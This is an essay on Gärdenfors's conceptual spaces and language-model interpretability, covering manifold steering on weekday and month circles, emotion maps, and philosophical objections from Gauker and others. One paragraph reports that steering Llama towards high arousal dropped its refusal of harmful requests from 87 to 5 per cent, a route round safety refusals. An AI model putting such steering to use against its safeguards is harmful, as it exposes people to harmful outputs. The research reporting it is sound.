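They gave the model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation vector at the last token before the answer, in layer 28 of 32. They reduced each vector to the 64 dimensions with the most variation, then averaged the vectors of all questions with the same answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday. They then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

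They made a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of each day and added one more number for the probability of everything else. When the right answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. They averaged these lists by answer too, and measured the distance between two lists p and q as

d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

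The distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. A list with 0.8 on Friday and 0.2 on Saturday is about 0.45 from a list with those numbers swapped. The seven average outputs also formed a loop in calendar order.

Wurgaft and colleagues then tested whether days far apart on one curve are also far apart on the other, and did the same for months, letters and people's ages. The table shows how strongly distances along the output curve correlated with two measures of distance between activation vectors.

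| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because the team supplied the order of the letters and ages when fitting the curves. The distance from C to F along either curve is then the sum of three steps. If every step is about 2 long on one curve and 0.5 on the other, the two sets of distances correlate almost perfectly, even if the letters' positions in the model are random. For weekdays and months, the team worked out the order from the activation vectors, so the agreement there is more informative.

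### Two routes from Monday to Thursday

The stronger evidence comes from steering. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model from Monday to Thursday along two routes. One was the straight line between the average activation vectors for the two days, and the other followed the curve. They replaced the model's activation vector with each of 50 points along each route and recorded the output, averaged over 16 questions.

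The probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the team calls "teleportation". In some tasks, unrelated words became more probable near the middle of the line than any single answer.

An example with the days evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 shows why. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, the nearest days, and 1.22 from Saturday, the farthest. Questions about weekdays do not normally put the model at a point so far from every day.

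The team measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distances from the output curve over all 50 points. They used a different but closely related distance for this. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a route along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for activation vectors that would produce it, starting from the straight line. An R² of 1 would mean that the vectors the optimiser found lay exactly on the activation curve.

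| Task | Unnaturalness, curved route | Unnaturalness, straight route | R² of vectors found by the search | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight route was 2.8 times as unnatural as the curved one. But the comparison favours the curve, which was designed to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. A model put in its usual state for "Tuesday" can be expected to answer "Tuesday". Straight-line steering also replaced the whole vector, while curved steering changed only the 64 dimensions, so some of the difference may not be due to the shape of the route.

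The reverse experiment has neither problem, and I expect its result to hold up better. Requiring only natural outputs moved the activation vectors towards the curve, but not all the way, especially in the case of ages.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional space. They gave the model long random walks over a five-by-five grid whose squares were named with unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain". After enough steps, the model's activation vectors formed a bent version of the grid. Steering along the fitted surface could move the model's predictions up or down the grid while leaving their horizontal position nearly unchanged, as it should if the two dimensions can be adjusted separately. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

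Two other experiments suggest that the advantage of curved routes depends on the space. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), by an overlapping team, steered a model's predictions between bell curves centred on 300 and 700. The straight route left the predictions much too spread out when they centred on 500, while the curved route kept the bell shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial data with adjustable curvature and found that a curved method helped more as the curvature increased.

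### What lies between two days

In a colour space, the points between red and yellow stand for shades of orange. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the points between Monday and Tuesday stand for anything. They built the weekday curve for Llama 3.1 8B in the same way but steered in layer 2, leaving many more layers to process the change.

The output now moved in steps, changing little near each day and quickly between days. A small shift along the curve had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed may therefore come from steering close to the output, where changing the vector changes the probabilities fairly directly.

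The points between two days on the circle might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times caused a shift of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted for a train by about a minute, while an equally large move in a direction off the curve changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

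The vectors for uncertain sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly stayed in line with one of the two days rather than filling the gap between them, and they moved towards the centre as the wording became less certain. Text from the web didn't fill the gaps either. Different contexts shifted all seven days together, and after Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the vectors fell into seven clusters.

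This weakens the case for the weekday circle as a quality dimension. The circle puts the weekdays in the right order, but nobody has yet shown that the points between them have any meaning in the model. Weekdays may be a poor test because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also caution that researchers do not fully understand why models are less sensitive to changes in some regions than in others.

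### Adding months without turning the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by addition, rather than by the elegant method of starting at August and going halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

They showed this by moving part of the activation vector from one prompt to another. When they moved it from the question about August to an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. The addition happens in layer 18, but at the position where the model gives its answer, they could not reliably find the circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

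Layer 18 uses circles to represent numbers. On a circle with ten positions, 14 is at position 4, and on a circle with two positions, which separates odd from even numbers, it is at position 0. Several such circles together identify the sum. Feucht and colleagues traced this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

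All twelve researchers who make this qualification also worked on *Manifold Steering*. The qualification is compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding that intervening on the circles changes a model's answers. Moving a vector from August to September on the circle changes which month goes into the sum, even though the model does not use the circle to do the addition. So an intervention can show that a model uses the information in a shape without showing that it calculates with the shape.

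### Stories as paths through a space of emotions

Weekdays are an unusually tidy subject. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, apply Gärdenfors's theory to how a model's assessment of a story changes from sentence to sentence. They define a conceptual space C as a combination of independent attributes, and concepts as convex regions in it. Because a reader may be unsure where a story belongs, they add a "conceptual belief space" B, with a probability distribution P for each attribute:

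C = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

B = P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)

A story then corresponds to a path through B. Keeping a separate distribution for each attribute loses the correlations between attributes that Gärdenfors includes in his concepts. For example, someone who thinks a hidden fruit is equally likely to be green and sour or red and sweet would have to give a probability of a quarter to the fruit being red and sour.

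After every sentence of a story, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They used these ratings instead of starting from known attributes. They weighted the possible ratings by their probabilities, averaged them and divided by 10, so an even split between 7 and 8 gives 0.75. In one story, a boy falls into a hole and finds a group of trapped creatures. The happiness score drops when he falls and recovers when he rescues them.

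They also trained probes to predict these scores from the activation vectors for the story alone, without the question about emotions. On stories the probes had not seen, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's activations therefore contain information about a story's emotional tone even when the prompt does not ask about it.

The team mapped the emotions by reducing both the scores and the activation vectors to a few dimensions. The distances between emotions on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. Distances on the score map also correlated at 0.93 with those from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense). However, six emotions give only 15 distances, and placing happiness far from the negative emotions can be enough to produce a fairly high correlation.

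The most useful result is that the map helped predict the side effects of steering. For example, steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The map predicted the size of such effects with a correlation of 0.65 across pairs of emotions and 0.42 for six genres of story. If this holds more widely, a map could show researchers which other concepts an intervention is likely to disturb, which a list of directions alone does not.

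Steering along a probe's direction in a single layer did not work because later layers cancelled the change, so the team had to steer in seven layers at once. A single layer was enough when they steered with vectors made by subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from those for a contrasting set.

As a control, Bigelow and colleagues built a domain from six arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic. The probes did almost as well on it, with an error of 0.11, and distances in scores still correlated with distances in activation vectors at 0.71. So neither an accurate probe nor a match between the two maps is enough to identify a domain. The team suggests that the concepts were not entirely unrelated, since stories with animals often feature talking animals. The arbitrary domain did differ under steering, where its map did not predict the side effects.

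That is a promising criterion for a domain, but the evidence for it comes from three sets of six hand-picked concepts in one small model. The study also defines concepts as convex regions without testing whether they are convex. It isn't independent support for *Manifold Steering*, because all eight of its authors also worked on that paper.

### Emotions in larger models

Another group, at Anthropic, found evidence in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activation vectors for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text.

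The direction along which the resulting emotion vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Together they accounted for 41 per cent of the variation, so a two-dimensional map of emotions leaves out more than half of it. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by the match with people, and expect that a simple word embedding might show something similar. People wrote most of the text that such models learn from, so the model could have learned the arrangement from how they write about feelings.

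Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They gave the model pairs of activities from a set of 64, asked which it preferred, and converted its choices into scores similar to chess ratings. On average, adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed how strongly each vector's activation had correlated with the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the individual vectors causally affect the model's choices, but it does not show that the model uses the plane of valence and arousal. They also stress that it does not imply subjective experience.

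Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered along the plane itself. They worked independently of both groups, with one Llama and two Qwen models, and found 27 emotions arranged roughly in a circle. Positions along the valence axis correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of 44,728 words, but positions along the arousal axis at only 0.23. Steering Llama towards pleasant or unpleasant changed the tone of its text by about 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale, as measured by a separate program. Steering arousal changed the intensity of the text with little effect on its pleasantness.

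However, steering valence in either direction also raised arousal, so perpendicular axes can have overlapping effects. Sun and colleagues note that people, too, tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing.

Steering Llama towards higher arousal also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, which few people would predict from a map of emotions. At the strongest setting, its refusal rate on one test fell from 87 to 5 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different part of the plane from words typical of compliance, such as "sure".

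### Curves and straight-line betweenness

Gärdenfors's theory allows circular dimensions such as hue, but curvature is a problem for his claim that natural properties are convex. If the days of the week are arranged in a circle on a flat plane, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through no other day. The same is true of any two days, so every group of days counts as convex, including Monday, Wednesday and Saturday.

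Wurgaft and colleagues offer a way to define betweenness on a curve. They describe choosing a steering route as choosing how to measure length. If length is measured the same way everywhere, the shortest route is a straight line. If distance counts for less where activation vectors are common, the shortest route follows the curve. On the circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long and the arc is 2.69 long. If each unit of length counts as 1 inside the circle and 0.3 on it, the line is still 1.95 long but the arc is only 0.81. Tuesday and Wednesday are on the arc, so they then lie between Monday and Thursday, as they should.

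This fixes betweenness but gives odd results for convexity. The shortest way round the circle from Monday to Friday goes through Sunday and Saturday, which takes three steps instead of four. A convex region that contains Monday and Friday must also include the weekend, so "working day" is not a convex property, although it is as natural a grouping of days as any. It would satisfy Mormann's weaker condition, connectedness.

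The measure of length also needs a justification. If it is based on how common activation vectors are, betweenness depends on what the model usually processes. Wurgaft and colleagues' other curved measure is based on how much the output changes at each step. This is closer to Gärdenfors's idea that distance represents similarity, because two states are then close if the output changes little between them.

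Curved domains may be fairly common. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that several open models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. A probe can recover their positions in the sky from this sphere with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees. A straight line between two stars passes through the inside of the sphere, where points don't correspond to any position in the sky.

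Whether a straight line between two points on a shape makes sense seems to depend on what lies inside the shape. A straight line across the hue circle passes through duller but still visible colours. The plane of emotions may be similar, with milder feelings near the middle. Sun and colleagues got gradual effects by steering in that plane, which is consistent with this. In the weekday plane, vectors closer to the centre came from sentences that left the day less certain, so a line across the circle passes through uncertainty about the day rather than through the days in between.

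## Can a region be part of a thought?

Unlike the region for red in colour space, the thought that an apple is red can be true or false, and people can believe, doubt or deny it. Gärdenfors holds that humans think in symbols and that the symbols get their meaning from conceptual spaces, so he needs to explain how regions contribute to complete thoughts. The philosopher Christopher Gauker argues that regions cannot be parts of thoughts.

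### Gauker's argument

Gauker (2007), in *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts*, uses "similarity space" for any space whose dimensions are respects in which objects can differ. He aims his argument at Gärdenfors and Paul Churchland, who both identify concepts with regions of such spaces. It has two premises:

1. Concepts are components of judgements.
2. Regions of a similarity space cannot be components of judgements.

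It follows that concepts are not regions. The argument is valid, so a defender of Gärdenfors has to reject one of the premises.

Premise 1 depends on what we mean by a concept. In *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, Gauker (2017) defines concepts as "the building blocks of the kinds of thoughts expressed in sentences". For example, the thought that some mammals lay eggs contains the concept of a mammal, much as the sentence contains the word "mammals". Gärdenfors can't avoid the problem by using "concept" to mean whatever explains how people sort things and judge them to be alike, because in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures* (Gärdenfors, 1995) he also uses regions as the meanings of words. If a region is what "mammal" means, it has to contribute something to the meaning of "some mammals lay eggs".

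### Three ways to build a judgement

Gärdenfors's 1995 paper gives the obvious answer to premise 2. A "location function" assigns a point to every named individual, and each simple predicate has a region. "Fido is a dog" is then true if Fido's point lies in the region for dogs. Different location functions describe different ways things could be, so they can be used in place of logicians' possible worlds. Some truths follow from the geometry alone. For example, nothing can be green and blue all over, because the regions for green and blue do not overlap.

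This gives a condition for a sentence to fit a space, but a point in a region is not yet a judgement, because every point lies in many regions. Gauker gives a useful example, although he uses it to argue that perceptions do not contain concepts. Someone looks at a brown wooden Windsor armchair. The content of the perception could be "that's a chair", "that's a Windsor chair" or "that's a wooden piece of furniture", and Gauker sees no way to choose among them. The armchair's point lies in all three regions. But a person can judge that it is a chair without judging that it is a Windsor chair, so the position of the point does not determine which judgement the person makes.

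A second option is to represent general judgements by relations between regions. "Whales are mammals" would then correspond to a whale region inside the mammal region. Suppose a child thinks that whales are fish, then learns that they are mammals, and the whale region moves. If the concept is the region, the child now has a different concept, so the old and new thoughts are about different things and do not contradict each other. Edouard Machery, who reviewed Gauker's 2011 book *Words and Images* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Gauker uses a version of this argument against Gärdenfors. Machery considers it a poor argument because a concept can survive a change if the later version is psychologically continuous with the earlier one, and he seems right. But this reply does not explain how a child can merely wonder whether whales are mammals, since the whale region has to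 be somewhere while the child wonders, and its position relative to the mammal region would already represent a judgement.

The third option, treating a judgement as a collection of regions, can't distinguish "dogs bark" from "no dogs bark" or "do dogs bark?", because all three involve the same regions for dogs and barking. Something else has to determine how the regions combine, as grammar does for words in a sentence. The objections to these options don't rule out every possible construction, but they show that a defender has to add something to the regions.

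### What Gauker leaves standing

Gauker still thinks that similarity spaces may model a kind of nonconceptual representation, and his 2017 paper develops this idea for perception. In this account, a perception is a mark in a perceptual similarity space, and the mark corresponds to a location in a space of the objective qualities that we can perceive. Some drawings can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Seeing such a drawing as a duck means placing its mark closer to the marks for ducks, which does not require the concept of a duck. Someone who learns to tell beech leaves from elm leaves has collected more landmarks in the space, so they can place the next leaf more precisely. A familiar dog can even become its own dimension, along which other animals are more or less similar to it.

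This treatment keeps much of the conceptual level, including similarity and learning from examples. But in *Words and Images*, Gauker denies that a mind without language draws lasting boundaries between kinds. A squirrel may decide whether a branch is close enough to jump to, but what counts as close enough shifts with the squirrel's state and needs. Gauker thinks a mind has reason to draw stable boundaries only because it has to decide whether to use a word, and he identifies concepts with words.

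Briscoe (2014), in a review of *Words and Images*, finds it implausible that stable boundaries require words. Whether a squirrel starts to bury an object may depend on how closely the object resembles an acorn, and a bowerbird may need to recognise a female before it dances. Machery adds that listeners treat all the sounds within the boundary for "r" as the same. These are good reasons to think Briscoe is right, and an image classifier is another example, since it applies the same boundary between apples and pears to every picture. But Briscoe grants that his examples do not show that regions are full concepts, and a boundary alone does not let an animal or a classifier think that something is not an acorn.

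### The pet fish

If regions are the meanings of words, there should be a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to take their overlap, so that "pet fish" is the region shared by "pet" and "fish". Philosophers and psychologists have long used this phrase to argue that prototypes do not combine. A typical pet is furry and warm, and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is not furry, warm or greyish.

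Lieto and colleagues explain why this is hard for logic, with a version of an argument by Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith. Pina is a zebra with polka dots instead of stripes. She might score 0.97 as a polka-dot zebra but only 0.2 as a zebra. In logics that allow degrees of truth, however, a combination cannot score higher than its parts:

value(A and B) ≤ value(A), and value(A and B) ≤ value(B)

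So if these values measure typicality, Pina cannot score more than 0.2 as a polka-dot zebra.

Overlapping regions avoid this result if one measures typicality from the middle of the new region. Suppose pets occupy a disc of radius 5 around (0, 0) and fish a disc of radius 5 around (8, 0). A guppy at (4, 0) is 4 away from the prototype at the center of each disc, so it is close to the edge of both. But it is in the middle of their overlap, so it is a perfectly typical pet fish.

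The same distinction may explain a well-known error. After reading about Linda, a politically active woman, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *Reasoning with Concepts*, Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez (2023) suggest analysing such answers in terms of expectations based on similarity. Linda can resemble a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller, just as Pina is a better polka-dot zebra than a zebra. Combining concepts can raise typicality but not probability, so a position on a map of similarities should not be read as a degree of belief.

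The overlap rule can still put the middle in the wrong place. Suppose people accept animals between 3 and 100 centimetres long as pets, and animals between 1 and 1,000 centimetres long as fish. The overlap runs from 3 to 100, and its middle is a fish about half a metre long, far bigger than a guppy. The boundaries of the two concepts do not indicate that people keep small fish. Some features also appear only in the combination. *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts* gives the example of living in tanks, which is arguably typical of pet fish but not of pets or fish in general.

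Some defenders of prototypes, such as Hampton and Jönsson in *Typicality and Compositionality*, reply that concepts can play their explanatory role without being strictly compositional. That is reasonable for "pet fish", since people who have seen an aquarium can remember what they learned there. But it would not help with a new combination such as "pet octopus thief", which people must interpret from its parts and whatever else they know.

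### Red wine and stone lions

Adjectives cause a different problem, because their regions seem to change with the noun. Red wine is purple and red hair is orange, so neither lies in the usual region for red. In 1995, Gärdenfors proposed contrast classes to solve this. The noun's instances occupy part of the space. One extends this part into a smaller copy of the whole space, then applies the adjective there. In a small colour spindle made from the colours of human skin, "white" names the lightest skin, even though it is pinkish.

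This rule works well for size. Suppose that dogs are between 15 and 85 centimetres tall, that chihuahuas are between 15 and 25, and that "big" means the top quarter of the range. A big dog is then taller than 67.5 centimetres, and a big chihuahua is taller than 22.5. A 24-centimetre chihuahua is a big chihuahua and a small dog, without contradiction. Unlike plain overlap, the rule gives the two words different roles, as English does.

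Using a contrast class does not help with "stone lion". Lions are alive and stone is not, so the two regions do not overlap, and the lion region contains no stone lions to form a contrast class. A better rule is to let the modifier override the noun where they conflict. Stone then replaces flesh in the domain of material, while the shape remains that of a lion. But the lion's roar, appetite and body heat also have to go, although "stone" does not directly name a value for any of them. People know which domains to drop because they know what statues are. Correlations between domains, which Gärdenfors includes in his concepts, could represent this knowledge, but the correlations for lions will not provide it. It has to come from knowing about statues or working out what being made of stone implies.

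### "Not red" and "red or green"

Logical words are harder to represent geometrically because they can produce regions that are not convex. The region for "not red" is everything in the colour spindle outside red. It is not convex, because a straight line from orange to purple can pass through a slightly dull red. The region for "red or green" consists of two separate pieces. The smallest convex region containing both would include grey, but someone who says an apple is red or green does not mean it might be grey.

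Gärdenfors can reply that he expects only natural properties to be convex, and that neither of these is natural. One can still form them from convex regions by taking everything outside a region or by joining two regions. This is a good reply for simple statements about a single object. However, these operations come from set theory and don't use distance or betweenness. They also give no prototype for "not red", since the middle of everything that isn't red need not be a typical example.

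A region for a single object's colour is not enough to represent statements such as "no apple is red" or "it is not true that every apple is red". In 1995 Gärdenfors acknowledged that theories of his kind, which treat meanings as mental structures, were still weak on negation and quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"). He saw their strength mainly in the analysis of single words.

### Ann loves Bob

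Relations need a larger space. "Taller than" can be represented with pairs of heights instead of single heights. If Ann is 180 centimetres tall and Bob is 170, the pair (180, 170) lies in the region where the first number is greater than the second, while (170, 180) does not. This region is convex, and it distinguishes "Ann is taller than Bob" from "Bob is taller than Ann".

Spatial relations can be even easier. Lieto and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. If B sits to the right of A, and C to the right of B, then C normally sits to the right of A. Around a small round table, though, C may be opposite A. Logical axioms that covered such cases would be long and complicated, but a plan of the table shows directly where C sits relative to A.

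Love is harder to represent as a region than height or seating. Suppose that Bob has a twin, Bill, with the same qualities on every dimension, and that Ann loves Bob but not Bill. The twins occupy the same point, so no region of pairs can contain (Ann, Bob) and leave out (Ann, Bill). Their positions in a room could distinguish them, but Ann would still love Bob if he and Bill swapped seats. A dimension for being loved by Ann would also separate them, but then every possible lover would need a dimension, and the relation would be listed rather than follow from the geometry. "Carol doubts that Ann loves Bob" is harder still to represent, because it contains another whole thought.

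### Leaving the logic to symbols

One response is to accept the limit and add a symbolic layer. Lieto and colleagues connect this with the hypothesis that people have two kinds of mental process. Fast, automatic processes recognise Fido as a dog because he barks and wags his tail, while slow, deliberate ones work out where a concept belongs in a taxonomy. They conclude that typicality and full compositionality probably need different forms of representation, and so different components of a cognitive architecture. DUAL PECCS, the program that classes a whale as a mammal despite its fishlike features, divides the work this way.

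This is the most practical reply to Gauker, but it concedes much to him. If the symbolic component contains the judgements, its symbols are the parts of those judgements, and the regions only help determine what the symbols mean. Gärdenfors can accept this, since he never wanted to eliminate symbols. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn would add that it is then the symbols that explain thought.

Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez reject the assumption that inference is always a relation between sentences, and try to explain part of reasoning through the structure of a conceptual space. If we see that an apple is red, we expect it to be sweet, because colour and taste are correlated in apples. If we learn that dogs have some property, we more readily expect it of wolves, because wolves are close to dogs in the space. Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez also treat "tigers are striped" as an expectation that can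 be stronger or weaker, instead of asking under what conditions it is true.

This account explains inferences that formal logic ignores, and it fits the geometry well. But its model of expectations starts after someone has learned that a thing is, say, a bird, and gives the properties to expect of it. The space does not contain that first piece of information in a form that one could deny or suppose for the sake of argument. The model also covers only the properties of objects, not the relations between them.

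### Adding an algebra

Other researchers have tried to give the spaces more mathematical structure. Chella and colleagues cite the model in *Hierarchical conceptual spaces for concept combination* (Lewis and Lawry, 2016) as one that reconciles typicality with composition. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together. Their spaces are built from domains, and a "fuzzy" concept C gives each point z a score C(z) between 0 and 1. For any two points z and z′ and any p between 0 and 1, the scores must satisfy

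C(p·z + (1 − p)·z′) ≥ C(z)ᵖ · C(z′)¹⁻ᵖ

This is a graded version of convexity. If two points both score 0.8, every point between them must score at least 0.8.

Multiplying two such concepts gives another concept, so "red and round" is easy to express, but "not red" is harder. Suppose that redness along one dimension follows the bell curve e^(−x²/2), which is 1 at the prototype and about 0.14 at a distance of 2 on either side. If "not red" is 1 minus this score, the two outer points score about 0.86 and the prototype between them scores 0. This breaks the rule, so "not red" is not a concept in this sense. Multiplication also brings back the problem with Pina, because the product of two scores below 1 is lower than either, unless somebody rescales it. Tull and colleagues also describe a version based on the mathematics of quantum theory, which can represent correlations between domains. Their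 framework handles combinations of domains much better than negation.

The linguist James Pustejovsky makes a broader complaint. Pustejovsky (2026), in *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics*, argues that ordinary vector spaces have no built-in way to say which kind of combination is taking place, or which participant has which role. He is writing about word embeddings and transformers, but the complaint applies equally to a conceptual space that has only distances and regions. He proposes a richer way to multiply vectors:

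ab = a · b + a ∧ b

The first term is the usual measure of how well two vectors line up. The second represents the plane they span, and it changes sign when the vectors are swapped. For a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 3), the first term is 2 in either order, while the second is 6 for ab and −6 for ba.

If the change of sign applied directly to Ann and Bob, "Bob loves Ann" would be the opposite of "Ann loves Bob", although both may be true. Pustejovsky instead binds each participant to a role, as in "lover ∧ Ann" and "beloved ∧ Bob". His algebra also separates objects into grades. A two-place relation has grade 2, filling one place reduces it to grade 1, and filling the other leaves a single number, which can serve as a truth value. This is the sort of structure that Gauker's argument requires, because the result can be true or false. However, a space with n dimensions becomes an algebra with 2ⁿ dimensions,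 or 1,024 when n is ten.

A trained network may have structure that the algebra lacks. For example, a network can learn one matrix, L, for lovers and another, B, for the people they love. Using only ordinary multiplication and addition, it can then represent "Ann loves Bob" as L·ann + B·bob and "Bob loves Ann" as L·bob + B·ann, which are different vectors. Pustejovsky accepts that networks can learn composition from data, but objects that nothing in the mathematics makes it explicit.

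### Topics and claims

These arguments matter most for interpreting a language model when an activation vector seems to have an obvious meaning. Suppose a model processes "The meeting is not on Monday" and its vector lies near Monday on the weekday circle. A researcher who reads the vector as "Monday" has found the topic of the sentence but may have missed the "not". Similarly, a direction for fraud could be active because the model is describing a fraud, denying that one took place, or planning one.

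In its simplest form, the linear representation hypothesis has the same gap. If the vector for "Ann loves Bob" were the sum of the vectors for Ann, love and Bob, it would be identical to the vector for "Bob loves Ann". A model that can answer questions about who loves whom must encode the difference somewhere. It could use separate directions for the two roles, or it could rely on the transformer's separate vector for each token. A list of active concepts that leaves out this information may be accurate and still fail to distinguish the two sentences.

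Natural language descriptions of activation vectors have an advantage here, since a sentence can include "not" and specify who did what. But the descriptions may be unfaithful, so they need the same kind of test as a map. One could take pairs of prompts that differ only in a "not" or in the order of two names, and find where their activation vectors differ. If moving one vector to the other's position reverses the model's answers to later questions without changing the topic, the difference carries information about what the model treats as true.

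Inference needs a further test, because a map may not show how the model reaches a point on it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gets from one month to another by addition, even though a circle of months suggests rotation.

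## Are human concepts the right thing to look for?

Most of the spaces that researchers have looked for in networks, such as those for colours, tastes, emotions and days of the week, are based on human concepts. Gärdenfors took his best examples from human and animal perception, and a network trained on text or photographs may not divide things up in the same way. If it doesn't, a researcher who searches for hue and sweetness may find them only weakly represented and miss the dimensions that the network uses.

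### The case for human dimensions

People have to read the result, and familiar dimensions are the easiest to read. In *Semantically Deficient Models of Cognition* (2026), the fourth paper in his dissertation, Scholz gives a more principled argument for interpretable spaces. He starts from the philosopher Nina Poth's criticism of Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths's 2001 model of how people generalise.

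Suppose someone learns that one mushroom is poisonous and has to decide whether to avoid another. In the model, the learner considers many sets of mushrooms that might be the poisonous ones, and prefers small sets that contain all the examples so far. If one set is half the size of another, each example is twice as probable under it, so three examples are 2³ = 8 times as probable. But the model doesn't explain what makes one set smaller than another, or why a given mushroom belongs to a set. Poth calls this "semantic opaqueness" and proposes measuring a set's size by the volume of a region in a conceptual space, whose dimensions might include the colour and shape of the cap.

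Scholz relates this complaint to the opacity of AI systems, using three terms from Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine. Access opacity means people cannot understand a system's structure and functioning. Link opacity means the system predicts something in the world without helping anyone understand it. Semantic opacity means the system stores information in a form its users cannot interpret. Cognitive scientists can follow every step of Tenenbaum and Griffiths's calculation, so it has no access opacity for them. Scholz argues that the calculation is semantically opaque, and that in a model of cognition this also produces link opacity.

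Scholz argues that a model of flexible behaviour should "reveal to cognitive scientists how content is efficacious in producing behavior", a requirement he calls the explanatory constraint. Physiology is enough to explain why a frog snaps at any black moving dot. But an ant that fails to find its nest, because an experimenter has moved it, begins a special search, and describing this as a failed attempt to get home requires attributing some representation of the nest to the ant. Scholz thinks conceptual spaces can meet the constraint because their distances stand for similarities that affect how people generalise. He thinks neural networks meet it poorly because their content is spread over many units.

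One can dispute the premise that explanations of flexible behaviour must mention content. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that only a model's mathematics contributes to the scientific explanation and that talk of content is a gloss. Scholz answers, following Albert Newen and Gottfried Vosgerau, that many mathematical functions fit the same mechanism, so choosing one already depends on what one wants to explain. He also accepts that a good explanation for a biologist may be a poor one for a programmer.

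Scholz applies the constraint only to models of cognition, not to opaque AI in general. To use it in interpretability, one has to reverse the roles and treat the network as the thing to explain and the conceptual space as the model. The constraint still seems reasonable, because a description of how a network classifies fruit should show what the network represents about the fruit and how that leads to its answer. But this requires only content that researchers can interpret, and they can learn to interpret dimensions they did not start with.

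### Comparing spaces without matching their axes

A researcher who finds a direction in a network and calls it sweetness faces a problem that Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised against Paul Churchland, who wanted to explain similarity of meaning by closeness in the state spaces of brains. A point at (3, 4) in a space of sweetness and saltiness is not close in meaning to a point at (3, 4) in a space of hue and brightness. Comparing positions in two people's spaces therefore presupposes that the spaces have the same dimensions, which requires a criterion for when two dimensions are the same. Churchland had hoped to do without sameness of meaning, but he seems to need it for the axes. Fodor and Lepore (1999) conclude in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that nobody knows how to construct a notion of similar meaning, for much the same reasons that nobody knows how to construct one of identical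 meaning.

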